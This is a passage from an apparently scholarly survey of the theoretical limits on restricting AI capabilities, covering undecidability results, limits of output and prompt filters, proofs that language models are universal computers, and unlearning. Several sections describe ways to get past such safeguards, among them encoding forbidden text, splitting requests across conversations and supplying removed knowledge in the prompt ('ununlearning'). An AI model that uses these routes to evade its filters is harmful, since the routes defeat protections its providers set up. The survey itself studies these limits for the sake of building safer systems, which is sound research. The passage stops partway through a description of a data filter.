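In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that halting is far from the only property that no procedure can determine for every program. The same is true of any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of whether a program accepts exactly one password.

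The proof is a general form of HaltHarm. Call the property P, and consider a program that runs forever on every input. Assume that this program lacks P. (If it has P, the argument works just as well for the property of lacking P, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other.) Pick any program Q that has P. Then, for any Turing machine T and input I, build a program N that takes an input x and works as follows:

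1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Run Q on x and return whatever Q returns.

If T halts on I, N computes exactly what Q computes, so N has P. If T never halts on I, N runs forever on every input, so it lacks P. A procedure that could decide P for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem is easy to overstate. It rules out a procedure that works for every program, but someone may still be able to settle the matter for a particular program. It also covers only properties of what a program computes. Having ten states, for instance, is a property of only some Turing machines, yet anyone can check for it by counting. A limit on running time also falls outside the theorem, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same thing.

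Fox suspects that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containment either. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then give a harmless answer. Its output would match that of a machine that never wrote the secret, but somebody watching the tape would have learned it. Lampson worried about leaks like this, which don't go through the output. If containment includes preventing them, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and it remains open whether containment is decidable.

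This correction is fair but gives a builder little help. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it means only that no harmful output appears, which is how Alfonseca and colleagues define it and what most restrictions on models concern. He sees reasons to expect undecidability even under his wider definition. The useful part of his reply is his point about running time, because a builder can set a time limit and a checker can test whether a program keeps to it.

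### A checker that may refuse

Harm has to be right both when it returns true and when it returns false. A cautious checker, like the Linux verifier for eBPF programs, only has to be right when it accepts a program, and may reject some programs that are safe.

Suppose a machine must never print 0, and users can supply any program for it. The checker runs a copy of each program in isolation for at most 100 rounds of its loop. It accepts the program if the copy stops within 100 rounds without printing 0, and otherwise refuses it. No accepted program will ever print 0, provided that the real run gets the same input as the trial run and nothing else can make the two runs differ.

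A set of 100 harmless programs, one for each starting number from 1 to 100, illustrates this drawback. Each program halves its number if the number is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. It repeats this until the number reaches 1, then prints "finished" and stops. Starting from 26, the numbers are 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes 10 rounds. Starting from 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 rounds to reach 1.

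| Program | What it would do if left to run | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 26 | Print "finished" after 10 rounds | Accept |
| Start from 27 | Print "finished" after 111 rounds | Refuse |
| Print 0 in round 5 | Print 0 | Refuse |
| Print 0 in round 101 | Print 0 | Refuse |
| Loop forever without printing | Nothing visible | Refuse |

The checker rejects 15 of the 100 harmless programs. Raising its limit to 118 rounds would make it accept all 100, but each check could take longer, and it would still reject the harmless program that starts from 871, which needs 178 rounds.

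Any cautious checker that always gives an answer wrongly rejects infinitely many harmless programs, whatever limit or method it uses. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, someone could add those programs to it as a list of exceptions. The result would be a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints 0, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

How much these refusals matter depends on what people want to run. Linux programmers tolerate them, but users of a general-purpose model bring every sort of task, so a checker that accepts only what it can verify rejects much more of what they want to run. A trial run also shows only how a program behaves on the input tested. That is enough when the user supplies the procedure and the data together, but if the user asks the model to write a program for later use, the checker would have to consider every input the program might receive.

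### Judging text by its meaning

Most of what users send to a language model, and most of what it returns, is ordinary text rather than a program in a formal language. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied checkers for such text. They define censorship as a function that leaves a permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The rule for what is permitted can be about form, such as a ban on certain words, or about meaning, such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime.

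If the text is a program and the rule is about what the program does, Rice's theorem applies directly, so no checker can sort every program into permitted and forbidden by its behaviour. This holds whether the program is in the user's input or the model's output. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because their inputs and outputs have a maximum length and their memory is finite. They think the practical problem remains, and point to the long struggle to detect deliberately disguised malicious software.

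In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a further answer to the point about finite computers. A computer with M bits of memory can be in 2^M states, so a computer that could settle every question about it would have to be much larger, and would in turn need a still larger one to check it. Going through every state is certainly hopeless, since even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this again applies to a complete check, whereas the cautious checker above never looks at more than 100 rounds.

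Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on unlimited memory. If someone encodes a forbidden text in a way the recipient can reverse, the recipient gets the same content, so a rule about meaning has to forbid the encoded version too. A checker with access only to the model's output cannot tell which encodings the user can reverse. Since any text could be an encoding of some other text, the checker must either forbid everything or permit everything.

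The argument depends on the execution condition, which is that the model can apply whatever code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that language models often make mistakes at such tasks, although a model with access to a tool for running programs would make fewer. The argument also sets a very strict standard, under which even an innocuous text is suspect if any conceivable code would turn it into something harmful. A checker that only has to be right most of the time can consider which codes are likely. The strict result also doesn't cover a checker that reads the user's input together with the output, although Glukhov and colleagues expect that such a checker would still run into undecidability.

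Another of their objections applies to rules about form as well as rules about meaning. Something forbidden can be made from parts that are each harmless and have ordinary uses. A user can ask for the parts in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere, and a checker that sees only one conversation at a time has no grounds to reject any of them. This is the same problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

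However, the method's usefulness is limited because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that may output single letters of the alphabet. Any forbidden text can be assembled from these letters, but only by someone who already knows what to spell. In terms of the five conditions, the checker fails on admission, but the restriction can still hold because the user fails on possession. The restriction is weakest against users who know the overall plan and lack only some of the parts.

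Glukhov and colleagues also describe a cautious checker for text, which lets through only templates that the provider has approved in advance. For an email assistant, one template might be "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]". Software picks the template closest to the user's request and stores the names and dates separately. The provider can examine every template beforehand, and a coded message is very unlikely to match one by accident. However, the system refuses many safe requests, and the model loses most of its generality. If there are few enough templates and each one always produces the same answer, a lookup table could replace the model.

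More broadly, they recommend treating this as a computer security problem. A system can assign a trust level to each user, model, tool and file, and let a tool carry out only instructions from sources whose level is at least as high as its own. The system then doesn't have to judge what an instruction means, which was also the appeal of Lampson's rules.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

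A checker can find out what a program will do by running it under a step limit, but only if the checker can run as many steps as the model can. A filter that reads every prompt usually has to use much less compute than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences of this difference in compute.

Their main theorem is about a filter on prompts, and it has four important assumptions:

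- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Its designers can test the model with prompts while they are developing the filter, but the filter has no full access to the model's weights and design when it is in use.
- It must accept innocent prompts with high probability, and there are many different innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, however many computers work on them at once.

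Under these assumptions, for some models no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Cryptographers widely believe the last assumption, but nobody has proved it.

A second theorem covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. For every model, there is another of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. Neither the model nor the filter can measure this harm directly. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain kinds of customer. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the output.

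The theorems prove that some models defeat every external filter. Ball and colleagues go somewhat further, concluding that external filters cannot make a model safe and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They admit that the model they constructed may behave in a contrived way, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody used one, and cite a 2016 attack that took over $60 million from programs on Ethereum. This is a reasonable warning against relying on a filter for a model that nobody understands, but it doesn't tell builders how often a given filter will fail on a given model, which they have to measure.

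The assumptions also leave builders some options. A company that trained a model has its weights, so the assumption about access applies more to outside auditors and customers than to the company. The theorem about prompts doesn't cover the template scheme, because that scheme refuses most innocent prompts. It also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and that anyone with a safe system of that power could use it in place of the model.

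### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check every AI system, and propose building only systems that come with a guarantee. The builder starts with a finite set of components that provably have some property, and combines them only in ways that provably preserve it. Everything built this way also has the property, so nobody needs a checker that works for arbitrary programs.

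They are most interested in halting. An ordinary neural network has a finite number of layers, and each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a single pass through the network always ends. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, whether the network behaves acceptably is decidable, because someone could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and judge every output. But even a 100-bit input, about twelve characters of plain text, has roughly 1.3 × 10^30 possibilities, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years.

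Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the network produces it. If the output checker, also a program, rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer that the checker is known to accept. Everything the system returns therefore passes the check, whatever the network produces. As they acknowledge, all the difficulty is now in writing the output checker. If it has to assess meaning, the problems that Glukhov and colleagues describe apply to it.

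An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), explains how loops can undo the guarantee. A language model normally writes until it produces an end-of-text marker, which it might never do, so operators stop it after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent, a program that repeatedly calls the model and acts on the results, may run forever even though each call ends. Limiting the agent's total number of steps restores the guarantee.

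Melo and colleagues concede that halting only makes alignment decidable and doesn't guarantee it, although the title of their 2025 paper suggests that halting resolves the problem. Even decidability needs more than halting. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs a Turing machine T on an input I for n steps, and prints "bad" if T has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program halts for every n, but knowing whether it ever prints "bad" requires knowing whether T ever halts on I, which no procedure can determine in general. The builder therefore has to limit the length of the input as well as the running time.

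A language model's context window limits its input and a token limit caps its output, so the undecidability results don't strictly apply to a single answer from a deployed model. But these limits, like Ethereum's gas, do little to exclude a function that takes few steps.

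## Proofs that language models are universal computers, 2019 to 2026

Nobody designed language models to be universal computers, so the claim that they are needs a proof. Some published proofs concern an idealised, theoretical network, and others concern a model that people can use. This difference greatly affects what a proof implies for capability restrictions.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, it scores how relevant the positions in the text are to one another and mixes their lists according to the scores. This operation is called attention. Real models use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Many of the proofs use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the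 highest-scoring position or positions and is easier to reason about.

### A transformer for every function

A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so open-ended computation has to come from generating one output after another. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that for every Turing machine, there is a transformer that simulates it in this way, without any memory outside the network.

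A transformer needs one step that converts each input symbol into numbers and another that recognises the output meaning "accept". If either step could perform arbitrary computations, it could solve the whole problem without the transformer. Pérez and colleagues therefore allowed only quick calculations in both steps.

The transformer also needs the position of each symbol as input. Without it, the output depends only on the proportions of the different symbols, so the transformer can't determine whether a string contains an even number of a's. For example, it gives the same output for ab and aabb because both are half a's, although ab contains one a and aabb contains two. Real transformers get a number or code for each position, and the proof uses this.

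The proof unrealistically assumes that the network uses hard attention and represents its internal numbers as exact fractions of any length. Pérez and colleagues also pointed out that a Turing-complete network may be unable to learn algorithms in practice.

When judging a restriction, whether a proof covers one transformer or many matters more than these assumptions. The claim that for every function there is a transformer that computes it could be true even if each transformer computed only one function. A company releases one fixed model, so the argument about supplied procedures requires a single transformer that can compute every function when given the right prompt.

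### Answering without intermediate steps

A transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps is much weaker. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that no transformer with hard attention can do either of two simple tasks for inputs of every length. One task is to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s (parity), and the other is to check that every bracket in a string has a partner.

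The proof shows that, for any given transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols, say a tenth, so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not depend on the input's length. In a long enough input, some remaining symbol therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that symbol changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer must be wrong on one of the two inputs.

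The limit doesn't apply to every task. For example, a transformer can check that a string consists entirely of 1s, because it only has to look for a 0. Hahn also proved limits for soft attention, under some assumptions about how smoothly the network's output varies. Both results hold unless the number of layers, or of attention operations per layer, grows with the input's length.

Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. For the string 1011, a model can record after each symbol whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even, which gives "odd, odd, even, odd". Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol. Hahn's theorem is consistent with the theorem of Pérez and colleagues because only Hahn's theorem limits the number of steps by the length of the input.

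A builder could therefore try to remove universality by making the model answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. This would also make the model worse at permitted tasks that need such steps, and it fails if users can include each answer in their next request, because they then supply the steps themselves.

### One transformer, with a prompt for every function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer Γ, of fixed size, can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, which is the version of the claim that matters for capability restrictions. For every computable function φ, there is a finite prompt π_φ such that, when Γ receives π_φ followed by any input x on which φ is defined, it writes a finite chain of thought and then φ(x).

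The existence of such a transformer follows fairly easily from earlier work, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. A universal machine computes a single function, U(M, w), which is the output of machine M on input w, so by the 2019 theorem some transformer can simulate it. Describing M in the prompt makes that transformer do whatever M does. Qiu and colleagues contribute an explicit and much simpler construction, with limits on the resources it needs to run.

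They also explain why the theorem isn't trivial. Γ can't store every computable function, because there are infinitely many and Γ is finite. The prompt can't be a list of answers, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. The software that converts the input into tokens and extracts the answer can't be computing the functions either, because it runs in time proportional to the length of what it processes, and many functions take longer than that to compute.

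The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, A and B. Each tape extends without limit in both directions, each of its cells contains 0 or 1, and a blank cell contains 0. A head points to one cell of each tape. The machine has the following instructions for tape A and the same ones, apart from the shared halt, for tape B:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| AL or AR | Move the head of tape A one cell left or right |
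| A0 or A1 | Write 0 or 1 in the cell under the head |
| A!k | Go to instruction k if the cell contains 0 |
| A?k | Go to instruction k if the cell contains 1 |
| # | Halt |

After any other instruction, or a jump whose condition isn't met, the machine continues with the next line. Qiu and colleagues use two tapes because a two-tape machine can simulate one with any number of tapes with little slowdown. Translating a two-tape Turing machine with K states besides its halting state produces a program of 27K + 1 instructions, or 271 when K is 10.

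### A program that flips a bit

This five-line program flips the bit under the head of tape A, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

| Line | Instruction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A?3 | If the cell contains 1, go to line 3 |
| 1 | A1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | halt | Stop |
| 3 | A0 | Write 0 |
| 4 | halt | Stop |

If the cell contains 1, the machine jumps from line 0 to line 3, writes 0 and stops at line 4. If the cell contains 0, the machine continues to line 1, writes 1 and stops at line 2.

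In the prompt, the user writes the program's jump as a distance instead of a line number, with one plus sign for each line to move forward. This keeps the vocabulary finite however long programs become. The jump from line 0 to line 3 takes a token for the test, three plus signs and a closing mark. With the other four instructions and a mark at each end, the program takes 11 tokens. The full vocabulary has 23 tokens, including those for running programs and giving answers.

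Γ records each instruction in its chain of thought as it carries it out. If the cell contains 0, the record has three tokens: one for the failed test, one for writing 1 and one for halting. Γ has no tape, so it reconstructs the tape from this record. It calculates the head's position by subtracting the number of left moves from the number of right moves, then finds the most recent write at that position. If there isn't one, the cell is blank. It finds the next line of the program in a similar way.

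The example leaves out Qiu and colleagues' encoding of inputs. To distinguish an input of 0 from a blank cell, they store each input bit in two cells, a marker that is always 1 followed by the bit itself, so 0 is stored as 10 and 1 as 11. The head begins on the marker, so the program above would change the marker instead of the data. To flip a one-bit input in this encoding, a program must move one cell to the right before the test.

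### What a supplied program costs

If a Turing machine takes t steps to compute a function, Γ needs O(t log t) steps of chain of thought. The O means "at most proportional to, for large enough cases", with a constant that can differ between functions. For a computation of a million steps, log t is about 20, so Γ needs about 20 million steps times that constant. If the Turing machine has only two tapes, O(t) steps are enough. According to Qiu and colleagues, Pérez and his co-authors proved in 2021 that a transformer built for one function can match a single-tape machine in O(t) steps. Using one transformer for every function therefore takes little extra computation.

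The numbers inside Γ need O(log(n + t)) bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. This requirement grows very slowly, but a real model's numbers have a fixed size. In the proof, two attention scores that Γ must distinguish may differ by only about one over the fifth power of the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens, that is one part in 10^15, which takes about 50 bits to represent. Companies commonly run language models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so this construction couldn't run on them for long without changes.

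Γ is also not a language model in the ordinary sense. Qiu and colleagues chose its weights by hand to execute one instruction set, and it has no tokens for English words, so it cannot process an instruction like "flip the bit". Their worked example is a program that checks whether brackets match, one of the tasks Hahn proved impossible without intermediate steps, but the user has to write that program in full.

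### Lag systems

To prove something about a real model, researchers needed a universal machine that works more like text generation. They used Lag systems, which Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step, it finds the rule for the first few symbols of the string, adds that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. A language model also reads a stretch of text and adds to the end of it.

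Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time can simulate a Turing machine. The string contains the contents of the tape, and a mark on one symbol represents the position of the head. Three rules are enough to move the mark one place to the left:

- If neither symbol has a mark, add the first one to the end unchanged.
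- If the second has a mark, add the first one with a mark.
- If the first has a mark, add it without the mark.

Starting from a b c* d, where the asterisk is the mark, the string changes as follows:

| Step | String | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c* d | |
| 1 | b c* d a | a moved to the end |
| 2 | c* d a b* | b moved to the end and gained a mark |
| 3 | d a b* c | c moved to the end and lost its mark |
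| 4 | a b* c d | d moved to the end |

The mark has moved from c to b, and the symbols are back in their original order.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. A rule can change a symbol according to what is on its right, so information travels only to the left. To move one place right, a mark has to go nearly all the way round leftward, and the system needs several extra marks to detect when the mark has arrived. In the full simulation, a move to the left on a string of n symbols takes 2n steps, and most moves to the right take n(n − 1)² + 3n. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 200 steps to the left and 980,400 to the right.

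The string must also be able to grow. Each step deletes one symbol, so if every rule added exactly one, the string would stay the same length and the system would have a fixed amount of memory. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system is not universal. They therefore include a few rules that add two symbols, creating a new blank square when the head reaches the end of the tape.

### Gemini and Llama as rule followers

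Schuurmans and colleagues applied this method to a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols, which Neary and Woods had published in 2009. The resulting Lag system had 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They wrote a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro give the right output for every rule.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans repeated this proof in January 2026 with a smaller system of 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols and the rest add one. Google had retired the Gemini model they used for an earlier version of the proof, so outsiders could no longer check the result. They switched to a Llama 4 model from Meta, whose weights anyone can download. They ran an automated search for a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the rest of the input. The search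 used the rules the model got wrong to improve the next attempt.

The computation runs like this:

1. An ordinary program sends the model the system prompt and the first two symbols of the string.
2. The model replies with one or two symbols and a stop signal.
3. The program adds the reply, without the stop signal, to the end of the string.
4. It moves along by one symbol and starts again.

The researchers call this a proof by simulation. They set the model to always choose its most likely token and fixed all other sources of randomness, so the same input always gives the same output. The model can encounter only the 1,857 situations for which there are rules. If it handles each of them correctly once, it will do so every time, and by induction the whole computation will be correct however long it lasts. Testing those 1,857 situations is therefore enough to prove a result about infinitely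 many programs.

The system prompt contains the full list of rules, so at each step the model only has to find the right rule and copy its output. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that even a 4-gram model can simulate any Turing machine when run in the right kind of loop. A 4-gram model is a table that predicts each word from the three before it, a technique much older than neural language models.

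The method in the proof about a real Llama model is also far too slow for running programs in practice. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one square to the right could take 980,400 calls to the model. If the model sampled its answers and had an independent one-in-a-million chance of error on each call, it would complete that move correctly only about 38% of the time. Qiu and colleagues' construction is efficient, but it is for a transformer that nobody has trained.

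The proof also depends on one specific system prompt. A company using a Llama model as an airline assistant would write a different prompt and might train the model to decline unrelated requests. If the model refused to apply even one of the 1,857 rules, the proof would not hold for it. The assistant might still be universal with another prompt, but someone would have to find that prompt and get the assistant to accept it (the admission condition).

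### Untrained models

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* also examines untrained networks. Lewandowski and colleagues left the network's weights at their initial random values and used no system prompt. They trained only two small additional networks: an encoder that turns each of the 249 symbols into a code the random network can take as input, and a decoder that turns its output back into a symbol.

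Lewandowski and colleagues tested three designs: an attention network of the kind used in transformers; a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time while updating an internal state; and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. They tried each design with 30 sets of random weights. Once the network's lists of numbers had 64 entries, every run produced a code that made the network apply every rule correctly, within 20,000 rounds of training and sometimes after only about 1,000. Some smaller networks failed. The researchers conclude that training only makes the ability to compute everything easier to use and does not create it.

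A random network contains no information about the 1,857 rules, and without a system prompt it doesn't receive any in words. The information must therefore come from the learned encoder and decoder, whose training used the complete list of rules in every round. The amount is small, since choosing one of 249 outputs for each rule takes at most about 15,000 bits. But those choices make the system universal, and the researchers supplied them from outside the network, as they did with Llama's system prompt.

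The code can't do all the computation, though, because the encoder handles one symbol at a time and a rule depends on two, so the random network has to combine them. The code is also a fixed table for a finite set of symbols, so it can't carry out a long hidden computation of the kind that Pérez and colleagues guarded against. It is therefore more accurate to call the random network universal together with its code than universal by itself. Replacing the network with something trivial, such as adding the two symbols' codes together, would help show how much the network contributes.

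This code would also be hard for an ordinary user to obtain. Lewandowski and colleagues trained it by repeatedly measuring how changes in the code affected the network's output, which requires access to the network's inner workings.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs make different assumptions about the network and its surroundings:

| Proof | Network | Arithmetic | Where memory grows | What keeps it running |
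|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Designed by hand, one for each function | Exact fractions of any length | The network's numbers and outputs | Generation without a limit |
| Qiu and colleagues | Designed by hand, one for all functions | Exact, or with bits that increase slowly | The chain of thought | Generation without a limit |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | As the model normally runs | A string outside the model | An outside program |
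| Lewandowski and colleagues, trained | Llama 4 | As the model normally runs | A string outside the model | An outside program |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, untrained | Random weights and a trained code | As the network normally runs | A string outside the network | An outside program |

All of these proofs also assume that the network always gives the same output for the same input. Companies usually let their models choose among likely tokens partly at random, so a model that applied a rule correctly in a test could still misapply it later.

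The outside program is the most debatable item. In 2023 Schuurmans published a proof for a language model with an external memory, which he and his colleagues later criticised because the software connecting the model to the memory did some of the computing. Their newer program only adds symbols and moves along the string, so it contributes less to the computation. The setup still differs from normal use, because a chatbot predicts the next token from the latest text, whereas here the model reads from the front of a long string and the program adds its reply to the end. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this may seem peculiar, but point out that the two methods are identical whenever the whole string fits into the context window.

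The outside program also has to run on something, presumably an ordinary computer. A user with a complete program could run it on that computer without the model. The proofs therefore show that the model could run the program, but they do not describe a case where a user would need it to.

### The effect of a finite context window

Without an outside program, no real language model is universal in the strict sense. Suppose a model has two possible tokens and a context window of three. The window can then hold only eight different texts. If the model always chooses the same next token for the same text, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself forever. The same is true of a model with 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, though it has far more possible texts. A machine that must eventually stop or repeat itself can't carry out every computation.

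In practice, the limit is how much working fits in the window, and the repetition doesn't matter. Γ's record gets longer with every instruction, even if the program keeps rewriting the same few cells. If Γ had a window of one million tokens, no program could run for more than a million steps, and long inputs or prompts would reduce that further. Many useful procedures take far fewer steps, so a restriction that relied on the window would stop only the long ones.

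The Llama proof shows that a user can work around the context window's limit by calling the model repeatedly. Each call contains only the rules and two symbols, and the model never replies with more than two symbols, but the string stored outside the model can grow without limit. Capping the length of each reply would therefore not remove universality for anyone who can keep calling the model and store the results. Limiting the total number of calls would be more effective, but it would have the same drawbacks as Ethereum's gas.

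### Universality without knowledge

These results support one part of the argument that supplied procedures defeat restrictions, namely that removing knowledge from a model does not in itself remove universality. Γ has no knowledge of chemistry or anything else beyond its 17 or so instructions and marks for reading programs, yet it can execute a program for any computable function. The random networks had no training data to filter. Data filtering and unlearning remove facts and skills, and there is no reason to expect the ability to follow rules to disappear with them. Someone would still have to test each altered model again, since a builder could damage a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, but such a model would be of little use.

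The same results show that universality is a poor measure of what a model can usefully do. A 4-gram table and a random network with a suitable code are both universal, so the term does not distinguish the most capable model from one that produces gibberish. In principle, an untrained network could carry out any procedure a person could write down, given the right input, but nobody worries that a user will get dangerous help from one. Training must therefore add whatever makes a supplied procedure a practical threat to a restriction.

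### Programmability

Lewandowski and colleagues use "programmability" to mean how easy it is to find an input that makes a system perform a wanted computation. A trained model is highly programmable for anyone who can write in a language it has learned. An untrained network may be able to compute the same functions, but its user first needs a special code. The definition is informal and depends on the user, since a prompt that is obvious to a chemist may not occur to someone else.

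On this view, most of what developers do after the initial training makes a model easier to program. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions lets users ask for things in fewer, plainer words. Training it to reason before it answers moves some of the search for a good prompt from the user to the model. Worked examples, or a request to think step by step, make the model more likely to interpret an instruction as the user intended.

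Lewandowski and colleagues argue that when other researchers find that language models can't plan or do logic, the prompts are at fault, because a suitable one must exist. But a suitable prompt is guaranteed to exist only with the outside program and unlimited memory that their proof allows. A model that has to answer at once is subject to limits like Hahn's, and one with a finite context window can't complete a computation that needs more space than the window provides, whatever the prompt. Even where a suitable prompt exists, it may be as long and unnatural as a list of 1,857 rules, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that searching for long prompts is difficult.

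For a builder, programmability is a more useful idea than universality because it comes in degrees. The builder wants a model that is easy to program for permitted functions and hard to program for excluded ones. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes this harder to achieve, because the model also gets better at following instructions for an excluded task. Removing knowledge helps, because a user who could previously name the task in a few words must now find the missing material, put it into the prompt and get the model to apply it.

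## Removing knowledge from a model and supplying it again, 2023 to 2026

Removing knowledge from models rests on the hope that a model can't pass on something it never learned, even if it complies with every request. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them, run them without the company's filters and train away their refusals. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, explains that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject is unlikely to help with it, even if all its other safeguards have failed.

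A builder who relies on data filtering has to train a new model to change what was left out. Unlearning takes far less computation because it starts from a finished model, but it changes weights that also support permitted tasks. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data on request without retraining the whole model. By 2023 they were also trying to remove knowledge of entire subjects from models, such as the Harry Potter books.

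### Forgetting examples and forgetting a subject

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks, such as removing one person's data and removing a dangerous subject. They propose "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular training examples, which they call the forget set, and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent.

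Suppose a model learns to recognise shapes from a collection with many circles, a few stars and some other shapes. The forget set contains two of the circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises those two circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it may no longer recognise the star. After perfect unlearning, it recognises no circles or stars.

Triantafillou and colleagues define each goal by the model that the builder should end up with. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on the data D, S the forget set, and S_full every example of the concept in D. Then the goals are:

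- Untraining: A(D without S)
- Unlearning: A(D without S_full)

Because training is partly random, the aim in both cases is a model statistically indistinguishable from the ones such training would produce.

A builder who wants to restrict a capability needs the second of these models but usually has only part of S_full. If the training data included 10,000 papers on a subject and the builder has found only 100, perfectly untraining those 100 could leave the model's knowledge of the subject almost unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corruption.

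Their definition also leaves out general abilities that a model learns from many different examples, such as detecting edges in an image. Following written instructions is probably another such ability, so it is likely to remain after any particular set of documents is removed.

### Teaching a model about tigers again

In *UnUnlearning*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that the builder has removed a subject perfectly, and argue that this still isn't enough to regulate what a model does. They divide knowledge into basic facts, which they call axioms, and concepts built from those facts, which they call theorems. Their example has six basic features and three animals:

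| Animal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | is a cat, and is big and striped |
| Zebra | is big and striped, and gallops |

Suppose the builder forbids questions about tigers and removes the concept. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user can therefore write that some animal, under any name, is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning, which they define as using in-context learning to bring in knowledge that a model has lost or never had. In symbols:

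M(x) ≈ M′(p + x)

Here M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning, x is a question about the removed subject, and p is the text the user adds.

The builder could also try to remove some of the features, but a tiger is made of five of the six, and each of those five also belongs to a permitted animal. Without ears, eyes or tails the model can't recognise a cat, and without "big" or "striped" it can't recognise a zebra. The builder faces the same problem whenever a forbidden topic depends on ordinary school science that the model is meant to keep.

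The argument applies even to exact unlearning, which produces a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the removed data. No method can remove knowledge more thoroughly, but a model that never trained on data about tigers can still understand a description of a tiger in its input.

*UnUnlearning* contains no measurements. Its conclusion depends on how well a model learns from its input, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description. The example is also very favourable, because the missing definition is one line long and widely known. To restore a subject made up of thousands of connected facts, someone would have to find those facts, fit them into the context window and rely on the model to combine them correctly. The argument therefore shows that removing knowledge does not affect the condition of admission, but it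 leaves open whether the conditions of possession and execution are met.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that builders also need filters, although filters have limits too. Another option they consider is teaching the model explicitly that some subjects are off limits. The builder would have to foresee every such subject, and users could infer from a refusal that their request was close to something forbidden.

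### Models trained without the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The filters targeted the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test. Its questions cover fairly harmless facts related to dangerous knowledge, so researchers can publish work on them.

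The filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of about 6,000 specialised terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks, which was the outcome for about 91% of documents.
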